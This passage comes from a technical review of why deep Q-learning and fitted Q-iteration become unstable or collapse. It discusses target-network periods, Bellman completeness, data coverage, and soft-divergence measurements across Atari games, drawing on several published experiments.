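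Their other experiment trained DQN on LunarLander, using plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the usual Adam optimiser to stay closer to the theory. The learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.0001 within each target-update period. Some runs with short periods failed entirely, medium periods learned quickly and then stopped improving, and long periods learned slowly but succeeded. Increasing the period during training made learning much more stable, helping the runs that started with a short period without hurting those that started with a long one.

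These curves match the theory's account, but they cannot confirm it for DQN, because the intercept version of the two-state example also fails at short periods and converges at long ones, and it has no noise. To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary the noise and the features separately. The distinction matters for Atari, because the deterministic emulator produces little of the noise that makes long periods useful in the tabular setting. The constant c₂ stays nonzero in a deterministic environment only because the proof bounds the variance of the next state's value by the square of that value. The benefit of a target network in such games must then come mostly from something the tabular theory leaves out, and the interaction between states that share weights is an obvious candidate.

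Weissmann and colleagues also suggest updating the target network when the regression is accurate enough instead of after a set number of steps. For a table, their rule keeps a running average of the update errors for each state-action pair and updates the target once the mean size of these averages falls below 1/n² in the nth period. On the grid, this shortened needlessly long periods and improved convergence compared with a fixed period of a million steps. The equivalent test is harder with a neural network, because there are too many state-action pairs to list and small errors on the replay buffer do not guarantee small errors elsewhere.

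### How far the network moves between copies

In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) describe the choice of how often to update the target network as a trade-off between stability and recency, because copying the weights less often keeps the targets steady but makes them out of date. They measured how DQN's weights move between copies in four games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In 97.8% of snapshots, the current weights were closer to the next target network than the old target network was. On average, the distance was about 32% smaller.

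The average reduction gives some indication of how complete each regression is. If the weights quickly settled near a minimum, they would be close to the next target for most of the period, and the average reduction would be well above a half. Steady movement in a straight line would give exactly a half, and a random walk in many dimensions would give about a third. The measured figure is close to that of a random walk, which suggests that the weights are still wandering when the next copy comes. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns only the weights, which can wander in directions that barely change the network's outputs. But it does not support the assumption that DQN finishes one regression before it starts the next.

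Pleiss and colleagues use the current network to filter out stale targets. Their method draws more transitions than it needs and trains on those for which the current network supports the direction and size of the update. This raised the median peak score on ten Atari games by 38%, which suggests that stale targets considerably reduce the performance of DQN-style agents, although part of the gain could come from the change in which transitions the network learns from.

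## Small experiments that test the assumptions one at a time

In an environment with a few thousand states, researchers can compute Q* by storing a separate value for every state and action and applying the Bellman operator until the values stop changing. They can then compare a network's estimates with Q*. They can also swap an approximate part of fitted Q-iteration for an exact one, for example by using the true transition probabilities instead of samples. If a failure disappears after the swap, the approximation was one of its causes.

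Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, ran such tests on eight problems. Four are mazes with up to 64 × 64 squares, in which the agent has a 5% chance of moving in a direction it did not choose. The others are a row of states where the wrong action sends the agent back to the start, simplified versions of two control tasks (swinging up a pendulum and driving a car up a hill), and a random graph of 256 states. The networks had two hidden layers of 4 to 256 units each. Three versions of FQI add the sources of error step by step:

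| Version | Bellman update | Data for each regression | Sources of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact FQI | True rewards and transition probabilities | Every state and action, with chosen weights | The network and its optimiser |
| Sampled FQI | Sampled next states | Fresh samples | The same, plus sampling |
| Replay FQI | Sampled next states | Samples from a replay buffer | The same, plus data from old policies |

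Replay FQI differs from DQN mainly in that its data distribution stays fixed while each regression runs.

### Network size and divergence

Fan and colleagues' bound contains ω, the worst-case error in representing the Bellman update of a network with another network from the same class. To study this term, Fu and colleagues ran exact FQI with equal weight on every state and action, and measured how far the final estimates were from Q*. They then fitted the same network directly to Q*, which shows how close it can get without bootstrapping. Small networks were much further from Q* after FQI than after the direct fit, while the gap was small for large networks.

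Fu and colleagues suggest that a network trained by FQI must represent every function on the way to Q* (completeness), and not only Q* itself (realisability). They describe the gap between the FQI fit and a direct fit to Q* as roughly the inherent Bellman error, but the match is loose. At γ = 0.8, the two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy converges to the correct values, so the gap is zero even though the function class is incomplete. The gap measures how much harm incompleteness did in a particular run, which is arguably more useful for explaining failures than the worst case.

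Chen and Jiang warned that adding functions to a class can destroy completeness. In these experiments, larger networks did better on average, so the extra functions seem to have helped more than they hurt.

Fu and colleagues found divergence in only 0.9% of their experiments with networks, counting a run as divergent if its estimates grew beyond ten times the true values. Soft divergence instead means that estimates exceed the largest possible true value, which is 100 for rewards clipped to [−1, 1] and γ = 0.99. In that setting, an estimate of 50 for an action worth 4 would count as divergence only under Fu and colleagues' test, while an estimate of 110 for an action worth 60 would count only as soft divergence.

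They explain the low rate by error propagation. If the one-step error is at most δ at every state and action, the estimates end up within δ/(1−γ) of Q*. They point out that this explanation works only in retrospect, because nobody knows δ in advance. They also argue that the estimates cannot grow without limit if the data include every state and action and the regression is linear. The two-state example contradicts this. Its regression is linear and its data contain both states equally often, yet the weight grows by 18.8% per round at γ = 0.99. The argument holds only if one δ bounds the error in every round, and in the example the error grows with the weight.

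Broad data make divergence less likely. With data from state 1 alone, each round multiplies the weight by 2γ. Adding an equal amount of data from state 2 reduces the factor to 1.2γ if state 2 leads back to itself. If state 2 leads to state 1, the factor is 0.8γ and the estimates converge.

### Sampling error and overfitting

The other part of the one-step error in Fan and colleagues' bound comes from finite data. To isolate it, Fu and colleagues saved the sequence of Q-functions from one run and repeated each regression with the same target function but different amounts of data. They computed the exact Bellman error over the states and actions that the current policy visits. More samples reduced this error, as the bound predicts, and also led to faster learning and better final policies.

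Training on samples from the replay buffer gave a lower error than training on samples from the current policy, even though the error was measured on the current policy's distribution. The buffer was larger and more varied, and this outweighed the mismatch in distribution.

In replay FQI, learning was slow with too few gradient steps per sample, while too many made it fast at first but then caused the network to overfit, which lowered the final returns. Stopping each regression where the true Bellman error was lowest, or where the policy's true return was highest, improved returns modestly. Practitioners don't know these quantities, so the result only shows how much early stopping could help.

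These results suggest that DQN may gain some protection from overfitting by copying the target network before a regression is finished, though the Bellman update is then less complete. Fan and colleagues assume an exact minimum on the sample, but they also choose the size of the network to suit the amount of data. With a large network and a small sample, the exact minimum can be worse than stopping early.

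Large networks still did better than small ones despite overfitting, because the small networks' approximation error hurt performance more than overfitting did. In terms of the bound, the larger problem was ω for small networks and sampling error for large ones.

### Moving targets, changing data and coverage

Fu and colleagues tested whether fast-moving targets cause instability by replacing the Bellman update TQ with the blend αTQ + (1−α)Q. Ordinary FQI has α = 1, and a smaller α makes the targets move more slowly. At γ = 0.99, setting α = 0.1 weakens the contraction by raising its factor from 0.99 to 0.999. In most cases α = 1 learned fastest and reached the best returns. Only the two smallest networks, with 4 and 16 units per layer, did slightly better with slower targets.

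The two-state example suggests why slower targets could help a weak function class. When the estimates are w and −2w, exact regression multiplies w by −1.46 per round. Blending with α = 0.1 changes that factor to 0.75, so w converges. When the estimates are w and 2w, w still grows with blending, but by 1.9% per round instead of 18.8%.

The theorem also assumes that the data distribution σ is the same in every round. To see how much this matters, they measured how far the distribution moved between rounds under several ways of weighting the data, using exact FQI and a network with 256 units per layer. The amount of movement had little relation to the returns, and weighting by Bellman error, which moved the distribution the most, still performed well. So in these problems, breaking the assumption of a fixed σ did little harm. The oscillations that Gopalan and Thoppe found do depend on a changing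 distribution, but they used a linear function class, which was far more restricted.

Coverage mattered more. In exact FQI, weightings spread over many states and actions gave higher returns than weightings concentrated on one policy's path, in line with the concentrability term φ. The effect was less clear when the data came from a replay buffer. The table shows average returns over the test problems, scaled so that the best policy's return is 1.

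| Weighting of the replay data | 16 units per layer | 64 units per layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Equal weight on all states and actions | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Visits of the current policy | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Visits of the best policy | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| In proportion to Bellman error | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Prioritised replay (draws transitions with large errors more often) | 0.42 | 0.49 |

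Equal weights, which should give the smallest φ, hardly improved on no weighting, while weighting towards the current policy did much better. A plausible reason is that weighting a limited sample makes a few transitions dominate the loss, so a smaller φ comes with a larger one-step error, and the bound multiplies the two. A new method that Fu and colleagues designed to spread weight over states with large errors scored 0.43 and 0.51. Even on small problems, the best variants achieved only about half the return of the best policy. Divergence was rare, and most of the shortfall came from less visible errors.

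### Policy collapse without bootstrapping

Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025), in *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, applied the same idea to policy collapse. They used 20,000 CartPole transitions from a random policy, with a reward that is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is centred. The network took the four state coordinates and the action as input and had one hidden layer of 64 units, for 449 weights. They trained it for 100 iterations and tested the greedy policy after each one. They counted a policy as successful if it balanced the pole for at least 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting states.

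They then removed two suspected causes. To avoid bootstrapping, they computed the value of the next state by running the current greedy policy from there for 1,000 steps in a learned model of the environment. To avoid errors in the model, they replaced it with CartPole's true equations.

| Version | Value of the next state in the target | Successful iterations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural FQI | The previous network's estimate | 3.8% |
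| Without bootstrapping | Simulated play in a learned model | 23.1% |
| Without bootstrapping or model error | Simulated play with the true equations | 28% |

Bootstrapping caused a large part of the failures, and model error a small part. But 72% of the iterations still failed when every target was correct to within 0.005. In one run, iteration 18 produced a policy that balanced the pole from every starting state, and iteration 19 produced a bad one.

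To see whether the targets or the fitting caused this, Wissmann and colleagues saved the targets from each of the first 20 iterations and retrained the network on them from 100 random initialisations. In nearly every iteration, the resulting policies varied widely in quality, although they were trained on identical targets. Neither the training error nor the validation error predicted which policies would be good. Changing the number of training epochs or the early stopping rule had no significant effect on the spread.

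The bound on policy loss depends on the fit through the one-step error averaged over the data. If networks with similar errors produce both excellent and useless policies, that average can't account for the difference, which weakens an explanation based on the bounds. The theorem is still correct, because its multiplier is large enough to allow for both outcomes.

The versions without bootstrapping are also no longer neural FQI. Their target is the value of the current policy, so each iteration evaluates a policy and then acts greedily on the result. Small errors can add up over the steps of the greedy policy, as in error propagation. If the network is within ε of the true values everywhere, the new policy can be worse than the old one by up to 2ε/(1−γ), or 200ε at γ = 0.99. Rewards in this experiment are at most 1, so values are at most 100, and an error of 0.5 is enough to allow a complete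 collapse.

### Why the true values jump

Wissmann and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the shape of the function the network has to learn. They held the cart's position, its speed and the pole's angular speed at zero, and plotted the true action values for 10,000 pole angles. The values jumped up and down between neighbouring angles. The environment and the policies were deterministic, so the jumps were not noise. The fitted network's output was a smooth line running roughly through the average of these values.

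The jumps appeared even for a policy that always pushes left. The pole falls after a whole number of steps, so when a small change in the starting angle shortens the run from, say, nine steps to eight, the value loses the entire last reward. Near the angle limit the reward is about 0.5, so the jump is a little under 0.5. Policies that react to the state can produce larger jumps, because two nearly identical starting angles may lead to opposite pushes at some later step, after which the runs separate. Adding 5% random actions made the jumps smaller but did not remove them.

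These plots show the values of fixed policies, whereas Fan and colleagues assume that the Bellman update of every network in the class is smooth. In neural FQI the target is r + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′), where Qₖ is a continuous network and the next state s′ changes continuously with the current one. Taking a maximum does not create jumps, so the target jumps only where the episode ends. If the next state is just inside the angle limit and the pole is swinging back, its value under Qₖ might be 80. If it is just outside, the target is the immediate reward alone, which is at most 1. The smoothness assumption therefore fails in CartPole, but for neural FQI it fails in fewer places than the plots suggest. The jagged functions are a direct obstacle only for the two versions without bootstrapping.

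A value function can also be very steep without jumping. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) analysed deterministic environments where small differences between starting states grow like e^(λt) after t steps. They proved that if λ exceeds −log γ, which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99, the value function of a smooth policy has a Hölder exponent of at least −log γ/λ. They also proved that no larger exponent holds in general.

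Their example has a state between −1 and 1 and a cost equal to its distance from 0. Suppose the policy doubles the state at each step until it reaches the limit. The total discounted cost is 0 if the state starts at exactly 0, but about 91 if it starts at 0.001, because the state then reaches the limit after ten steps and stays there.

This steepness greatly increases the sample sizes in the bound. If differences double every ten steps, λ is 0.069 and the exponent is 0.145. With that exponent as the smoothness β in Fan and colleagues' rate, and four state coordinates, halving the one-step error takes about 800 million times as much data, compared with 64 times for β = 1. The bound would then give no useful guarantee for any realistic amount of data, but it still would not predict collapse, since a network that misses the fine structure can rank the actions correctly.

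### Whether a larger network would help

These results come from one benchmark and a network of 449 weights, so they support only limited conclusions. Fu and colleagues found that approximation error affected small networks most, and the same may be true here. All the data came from a random policy, which drops the pole quickly and rarely reaches situations such as a balanced pole near the edge of the track. The validation error averages over the same random data, so it could miss errors in the states that a good policy visits. Poor coverage could therefore explain part of the spread between initialisations, but the experiment did not vary coverage to test this.

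Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) provide some evidence on larger networks in *NFQ2.0*. They trained a modernised version of Riedmiller's neural FQI, with hidden layers of 256, 256 and 100 units, to swing up and balance a pole on a physical cart. The agent collected new data with its current policy as it learned. All five runs found a good policy within 120 episodes.

In all five runs, however, the policies got worse after about 200 episodes. Most later policies regularly let the pole leave the tolerance area or fall, or let the cart drift from the centre. Neither more data nor more Bellman updates fixed this within 500 episodes. The policies got worse even though the network's sigmoid output layer kept every estimate between 0 and 1, which prevented the estimates from diverging and in effect satisfied Fan and colleagues' ceiling on network outputs.

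Lange and colleagues also repeated one run with the same 134 episodes in the same order but different initial weights. The repeat's final policy needed an average of 104 steps to stabilise the pole, compared with 71 for the original, but its policy from one iteration earlier needed only 72. Results varied much more across Wissmann and colleagues' 100 initialisations. The larger network may be the reason, but the cost function, inputs and data also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of network size.

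The two studies also measure success differently. If 3.8% of iterations produce a successful policy, a run of 100 iterations still contains about four, and someone who tests every policy can keep one of them. Lange and colleagues report that early users of neural FQI on real machines did this by hand. DQN acts on its latest network while it learns, so each bad iteration reduces the reward it collects and also affects the data it learns from next.

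### Adding data can make estimates worse

Coverage is easier to study when the goal is to estimate the value of one given policy, because the data then need to cover only the states and actions that this policy visits. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) studied this case on six simulated control tasks in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*. They trained an agent on each task with DQN or a similar algorithm for continuous actions, and used its final policy as the policy to evaluate. They took the last hidden layer of the agent's value network as fixed features. The policy's values should be close to linear in these features, so realisability roughly holds.

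They then ran FQI with linear regression on a million transitions from the policy itself, which gave small errors, and added up to two million transitions from random or weaker policies. The original million stayed in the data, so the policy's own states and actions kept at least a third of their original share. Concentrability is a root-mean-square density ratio, so for this policy it could have grown by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7.

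The errors grew far more than that. In CartPole the true values averaged about 90. Of the four weaker policies, one pushed the error above 1,000 when its data was added, while the other three gave errors between 7 and 15. Across the six tasks and four weaker policies, the error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of 24 cases. In 19 of 24, it was larger than the difference in value between the two policies, so the estimates were not a reliable guide to which one was better. The researchers used the best regularisation strength for each case, which they could pick only because they knew the true values.

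A lack of completeness can explain this, but concentrability cannot. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues showed that each round of FQI multiplies the previous error by a matrix γL, where L depends on how the features of the next states relate to the features in the data. In the two-state example, L is 1.2 and γL is the growth factor, 1.188. If the features are complete, repeated multiplication cannot amplify the errors without limit. If they are not, whether it does depends on the mixture of data, as in the two-state example.

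They also proved that errors stay under control without completeness if the data are close enough to what the policy itself would generate. This condition is strict. In every direction, the average squared size of the next states' features must be less than 1/γ² times that of the data's features, which is about 1.02 times at γ = 0.99. The two-state example meets the condition only if state 1 makes up less than about 2.7% of the data. The example converges up to 3.9%, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

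To rule out the remaining explanations, a simulation used values that were exactly linear in 100 random features and noiseless data that covered every direction in feature space. The errors still grew exponentially over the rounds, faster with 100 transitions than with 200. Unlike this simulation, a DQN keeps changing its features, which may prevent such growth or cause it. The experiments show that features good enough to represent the correct values, including those a DQN has learned, are not necessarily good enough for bootstrapping.

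### Learning from another agent's data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied coverage with full-size networks on Atari. They trained pairs of Double DQN agents. The active agent learned by playing the game. The passive agent started from different random weights and learned from the same minibatches in the same order, but never chose the actions that produced the data. Over 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active agent.

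Both agents had the same network design, data and game, so φ and the bound were the same for both. The bound therefore cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The agents differed in how well the data covered the policy each ended up with. After 100 million steps, the two greedy policies disagreed in more than 75% of states on average. The active agent's preferred actions are common in its own data, but the passive agent may prefer an action that the data hardly contain, and then nothing corrects an estimate that is too high.

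Ostrovski and colleagues changed the data in several ways, most of which had the effect one would expect from coverage:

| Change | Effect on the passive agent | Expected from coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More random actions by the active agent | Smaller gap to the active agent | Smaller gap |
| Game sometimes repeats the previous action | No substantial change | No change, as the data contain no new choices |
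| Larger replay buffer for the passive agent | Gap appears later | Smaller gap |
| 10–20% of data from the passive agent's own play | Much smaller gap | Smaller gap |
| 50% of data from its own play | No gap | Smaller gap |
| More gradient updates on the same data | Worse performance | No change |

The results with the agent's own data fit a calculation. If half of the data come from the agent's current policy, the data underrepresent any state or action that this policy visits by at most a factor of two. If 10% do, the factor is at most ten.

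In another experiment, a trained agent was frozen and generated data for an identical copy that continued to train. The copy began with a good policy and data from that same policy, but its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. A frozen policy rarely takes any action but its preferred one, so the data contain little information about the value of other actions.

Bootstrapping was not necessary for this collapse. The policy collapsed just as badly when the copy learned from actual returns, which makes the problem ordinary regression. The copy's estimates were then accurate on the data but often wrong for rare actions. In the experiment with two agents, the passive agent's values became far too high. Using the active agent's targets removed this overestimation but closed only a small part of the performance gap. Overestimation and policy collapse can therefore have separate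 causes.

The copy had a small one-step error but very poor coverage, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing in that case. Among these experiments, this is the clearest example of a failure caused by violating a specific assumption, because better coverage reduced the failure and enough of the agent's own data removed it.

The passive agent's performance also depended on the network. When it trained only its last linear layer and took the other layers from the active agent, it performed as well as the active agent. On CartPole, wider networks reduced the gap between the two agents, in line with Fu and colleagues' preference for large networks, but deeper networks increased it.

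Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. Fan and colleagues assume a fixed distribution to simplify the analysis, but in these experiments a distribution that changed with the agent kept learning stable. An ordinary DQN corresponds to the active agent, so the experiments better explain why it can correct a mistaken estimate than why it sometimes collapses.

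### Measuring completeness and coverage directly

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to directly measure Bellman completeness or concentrability for neural FQI or DQN. The definitions make this difficult. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) defines the inherent Bellman error as a worst case over the whole function class, so measuring it for a neural network would require searching over all settings of the weights, with a perfect fit for each.

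Coverage has a similar problem. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even the coverage of the best policy cannot be computed exactly from data, because that policy is unknown. The constant φ involves every policy, and *A Tutorial* (2025) says the requirement to cover all policies is difficult to satisfy.

Small problems avoid part of this difficulty. When the transition probabilities are known, a researcher can compute the best policy, how often it visits each state, and the exact one-step error of every network in a run. The proofs need only those errors, not the worst-case error over the whole class of networks. Fu and colleagues' comparison between FQI and a direct fit to Q* seems to be the closest existing experiment.

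Recent theory has focused on removing the completeness assumption. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) weights the regression by occupancy, which is roughly how often a policy visits each state and action. The remaining approximation error is at most 1/(1−γ̄) times the distance between the true values and the nearest function in the class, where γ̄ is the contraction factor of the weighted regression. The two-state example shows why this can work, since it converges when the two states appear in the data as often as the agent visits them. However, the method evaluates one fixed policy. A DQN's greedy policy changes with almost every update, so the correct weights would have to change too.

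## Measurements of divergence across Atari games

Small problems can show why value estimates go wrong, but not how often this happens in the games DQN was built for. The largest direct measurement comes from van Hasselt and colleagues, who trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They tried 336 combinations of settings on every game and repeated each three times, for 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames. The combinations covered:

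- four rules for computing the target
- returns of one, three or ten steps, meaning that the target adds up that many recorded rewards before it bootstraps
- seven kinds of replay: uniform sampling, and prioritised replay at three strengths, each with and without a correction for the uneven sampling
- four network sizes, from roughly 44,000 to 2.7 million weights

The largest absolute action value was logged every 50,000 to 100,000 frames. A single estimate above the value ceiling of 100 counts as soft divergence, so a run with a brief spike is counted the same as a run whose estimates never came back down.

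### How often estimates passed the ceiling

No run overflowed, but soft divergence was common. To value the next state, the agent chooses an action and then looks up an estimate for it. Each step can use either the current network or the frozen target network, which gives four rules:

| Rule | Network that chooses the action | Network that supplies its value | Runs with soft divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
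| Q-learning | Current | Current | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Frozen | Current | 33% |
| Target Q-learning (the 2015 DQN) | Frozen | Frozen | Among the two lowest |
| Double Q-learning | Current | Frozen | About 10% |

When the same network chooses an action and estimates its value, the maximum favours actions whose values the network overestimates. Inverse double Q-learning removes much of this bias, and it diverged about half as often as Q-learning. Using the frozen copy of the network to estimate the value reduced the rate of divergence further.

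Plain Q-learning had a target period of one update, while the rules that take values from the frozen copy had a period of 625. The experiment therefore compares two target periods, and training failed far more often with the shorter one. The bounds for neural FQI do not include the target period, so they cannot explain the difference in failure rates.

The percentages average over all the other settings, and six of the seven kinds of replay were prioritised. With uniform replay, the rates were lower, at 52% for Q-learning and 2% for double Q-learning. The other settings also had clear effects:

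| Change | Q-learning | Double Q-learning | What the bounds suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From one-step to ten-step returns | 94% to 21% | Fell | Fewer failures, because errors accumulate less |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% to 77% | 2% to 23% | More failures, because coverage gets worse |
| From small to larger networks | 53% to 67% | About 10% at every size | Fewer failures from approximation error, more from sampling error |

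### The bound at the scale of these runs

The agents started learning once the replay buffer held 200,000 transitions, which takes 800,000 frames. The remaining 19.2 million frames allowed 1.2 million gradient steps and 1,920 target copies. After 1,920 rounds, the term in Fan and colleagues' bound that shrinks with the number of rounds is below 0.0002, negligible next to returns of up to 100. Almost all of the bound therefore comes from the one-step error.

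This calculation assumes that the network completes a full Bellman update before each copy, although it trains on only 625 minibatches of 32 transitions between copies. If each of these periods closed only a tenth of the gap between the network and its Bellman update, the initial error would be multiplied by 0.999 per copy instead of 0.99. About 15% of it would remain at the end of the run, and the corresponding term in the bound would be about 5,800. The term falls below 1 only if each period closes at least 55% of the gap. Van Hasselt and colleagues' results do not include this fraction, so we can't tell from them whether there were enough rounds.

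The sampling part of the bound is much worse. It grows with V_max² log N / n, and log N is at least roughly proportional to the number of weights. With n = 20,000 draws per period and the unknown constant set to 1, the one-step error is about 150 even for the smallest network. The bound is informative only when this error is below 0.01, so it is vacuous for every run in the grid, including the ones that learned well. Only the direction in which each term moves can be compared with the results.

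### Longer returns and prioritised replay

An n-step return multiplies the bootstrapped estimate by γ^n instead of γ, so each round passes on less of the previous round's error. At γ = 0.99, an error of 1 in every fit can add up to 100 with one-step returns, about 34 with three-step returns and about 10 with ten-step returns. Consistent with this, soft divergence falls from 94% of runs with one-step returns to about 68% with three-step returns and 21% with ten-step returns. The three-step rate is inferred from the overall rate of 61%, since each length makes up a third of the Q-learning runs.

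In the two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, with equal data from both states, exact regression on n-step returns multiplies the weight w by 1.2γ^n in each round. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 1.188 for one step and 1.085 for ten, so ten-step returns slow the divergence without stopping it. The weight shrinks only when n is at least 19.

Longer returns also fall outside the theorem. The recorded rewards come from the actions of older policies, so the target mixes the value of past behaviour with the value of greedy play, and repeated regression no longer targets Q*. This evidently did little harm in these runs, since ten-step returns also had the best scores.

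Prioritised replay samples each transition with probability proportional to |error|^α, where the error is the gap between prediction and target when the agent last used that transition. At the strongest setting, α = 2, the agent samples a transition with ten times the error of another 100 times as often. Making a state-action pair 100 times rarer in the data can raise the concentrability tenfold. The correction for uneven sampling scales down the updates from frequent transitions, but only partly. In this example, the frequent transition still has about 16 times the total weight of the rare one. Without the correction, the share of diverging runs was up to 10% higher.

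The direction of these results is consistent with the coverage term. But the experiment did not measure coverage, and prioritisation also makes the network train more often on the transitions where its error is largest. Prioritised replay raised returns in Fu and colleagues' small problems, but on Atari the two strongest settings, α = 1 and α = 2, were associated with lower scores and higher estimates. So coverage is a plausible cause of the extra soft divergence, but it doesn't explain how prioritisation affects performance.

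### Larger networks

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that Q-learning diverged more often with larger networks (67%) than with small ones (53%). They had expected larger networks to diverge less, because a network that could store every value separately would behave like a table, and tables do not diverge.

This runs against the approximation term ω, the error in representing Bellman updates, which should fall as the network grows. The sampling term instead grows with network size. The largest network has about 61 times as many weights as the smallest, or 135 weights for each of the 20,000 transitions drawn in a period, so the bound as a whole permits either result. But sampling error should also affect double Q-learning, and its divergence rate stayed near 10% at every size. The effect of size therefore seems to depend on how Q-learning computes its targets. A larger network may reproduce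 overestimated targets more closely, while a smaller one would smooth them out, but the experiment does not test this.

Networks of the two largest sizes played best, even though they also produced the most unrealistic estimates under Q-learning. Fu and colleagues similarly found that large networks did better on average.

Later work found that larger networks do not help indefinitely. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that simply adding parameters can hurt value-based agents, and that a classification loss scales better than the usual regression loss. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the scores of DQN and of Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, fell consistently as the networks became deeper and wider. The gradients in the deeper networks shrank almost to zero, which is a failure of optimisation. Bounds that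 assume the loss is minimised exactly exclude this failure, so they suggest that a larger network with enough data should do at least as well.

### Spikes and recovery

Q-value estimates often grew to over a million early in a run, then typically fell back below 100. Nothing in the bounds for neural FQI corresponds to this growth, because exact Bellman updates that start below the ceiling of 100 never exceed it.

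The guarantees do allow inflated estimates to recover. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, an exact Bellman update reduces the excess by 1%. Reducing it from a million to 100 then takes 916 target-network copies, or 9.2 million frames, nearly half of a run. Recovery can be faster when episodes end, because the targets for final transitions contain no estimate. However, the calculation assumes accurate fits, and a network that has just produced estimates of a million has been fitting badly.

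The two-state example shows the same spike and recovery when it has an extra learnable parameter. The version with one weight never recovers, so in this example the recovery depends on the function class.

The absence of overflow is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. If w in the one-weight example grew by a factor of 1.188 per copy, it would exceed the largest 32-bit number after about 515 copies, a quarter of the way through a run. Such growth would have been visible with plain gradient descent, but van Hasselt and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* (2022) points out that this keeps the steps roughly constant in size and so prevents exponential divergence. If the weights move at a constant speed, the output of a network with four layers of weights grows roughly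 as the fourth power of the number of steps. A run could therefore get steadily worse for a million steps without overflowing.

Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, found that DQN can diverge and stop working in realistic settings. They designed a variant with a convergence guarantee, which learned several difficult Atari games that DQN fails to learn and worked with discount factors of about 0.9998. With clipped rewards, the maximum discounted return is 5,000 at that discount factor, compared with 100 at 0.99. Their result is consistent with the Atari measurements because a run can fail completely without its values overflowing, so the absence of unbounded divergence does not rule out serious divergence.

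### Training without replay or a target network

Mnih and colleagues tested the two stabilising parts of the 2015 DQN by switching each of them on and off in five games. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, lists the scores, along with those of a linear function in place of the deep network:

| Game | Linear function | Deep network with neither part | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
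| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

*DQN and Atari Games* (Parr, 2025) gives the same scores to within a point. Without replay or a target network, the deep network did no better than the linear function in two games and much worse in the other three. Replay alone helped more than the target network alone in every game except Seaquest. Adding replay to the target network multiplied the score by 2.6 (River Raid) to 32 (Breakout), and adding the target network to replay raised it by 21% (Enduro) to 252% (Seaquest).

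The gain from replay is in the direction the theory predicts, since independent samples and broad coverage both tighten the bound. The gain from the target network is harder to explain. Fan and colleagues' argument about the variance of the targets implies little benefit in deterministic games, yet the target network more than tripled the score in Seaquest. Interaction between states that share weights is a better candidate explanation, but the ablation results can't confirm this because they include scores but not value estimates.

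The PQN algorithm, introduced in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), trains stably enough to be competitive with Rainbow on Atari without a large replay buffer or a target network. Instead, it collects data from many copies of the game in parallel and applies layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network.

PQN's performance depends on how its networks are normalised. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared versions of PQN on 26 Atari games, with ten runs per game and 400 million frames per run. Batch normalisation performed poorly throughout training when it used running averages of past statistics. It reached a final aggregate score of 4.59 when it used the current batch's statistics, against 4.14 for layer normalisation. Van Hasselt and colleagues' networks had no normalisation layers, so their rates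 of soft divergence may not carry over to agents like PQN.

### Soft divergence and scores

Runs without soft divergence more often had high scores. Van Hasselt and colleagues took the median across all 57 games of each configuration's largest value estimate and of its score relative to human play, then plotted the two medians against each other. In Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, high estimates also coincided with low returns early in training.

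This is a correlation across settings that affect scores in several ways. For example, ten-step returns reduce bootstrapping, but they also carry reward information back to earlier states faster, which could raise scores even if the estimates were the same. The causal direction is also uncertain, because an agent that plays badly collects a narrow range of data, which can make estimates worse.

The best single configuration shows that the link between soft divergence and performance is loose. It combined ten-step returns, the "large" network (the second largest) and uniform replay with plain Q-learning targets, which use no target network and had the highest overall rate of soft divergence. A designer who chose settings only by how rarely the estimates passed 100 would probably have rejected those targets.

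Most errors in the values also leave the estimates below the ceiling. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) ran Double DQN, which uses double Q-learning targets, on all 57 games with five runs each. At the end of training, its estimates were higher than the returns it then achieved in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. A soft divergence rate as low as 2% is therefore compatible with overestimation in almost every game.

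### Short runs

The runs lasted 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual 200 million. The best configuration averaged about 26 points in Breakout, compared with 317 for the full DQN in the 2015 ablation, although the two experiments evaluated their agents differently. Runs this short show the early spikes well but are less suited to showing collapses in which an agent plays Breakout well for a long time and then loses half its score.

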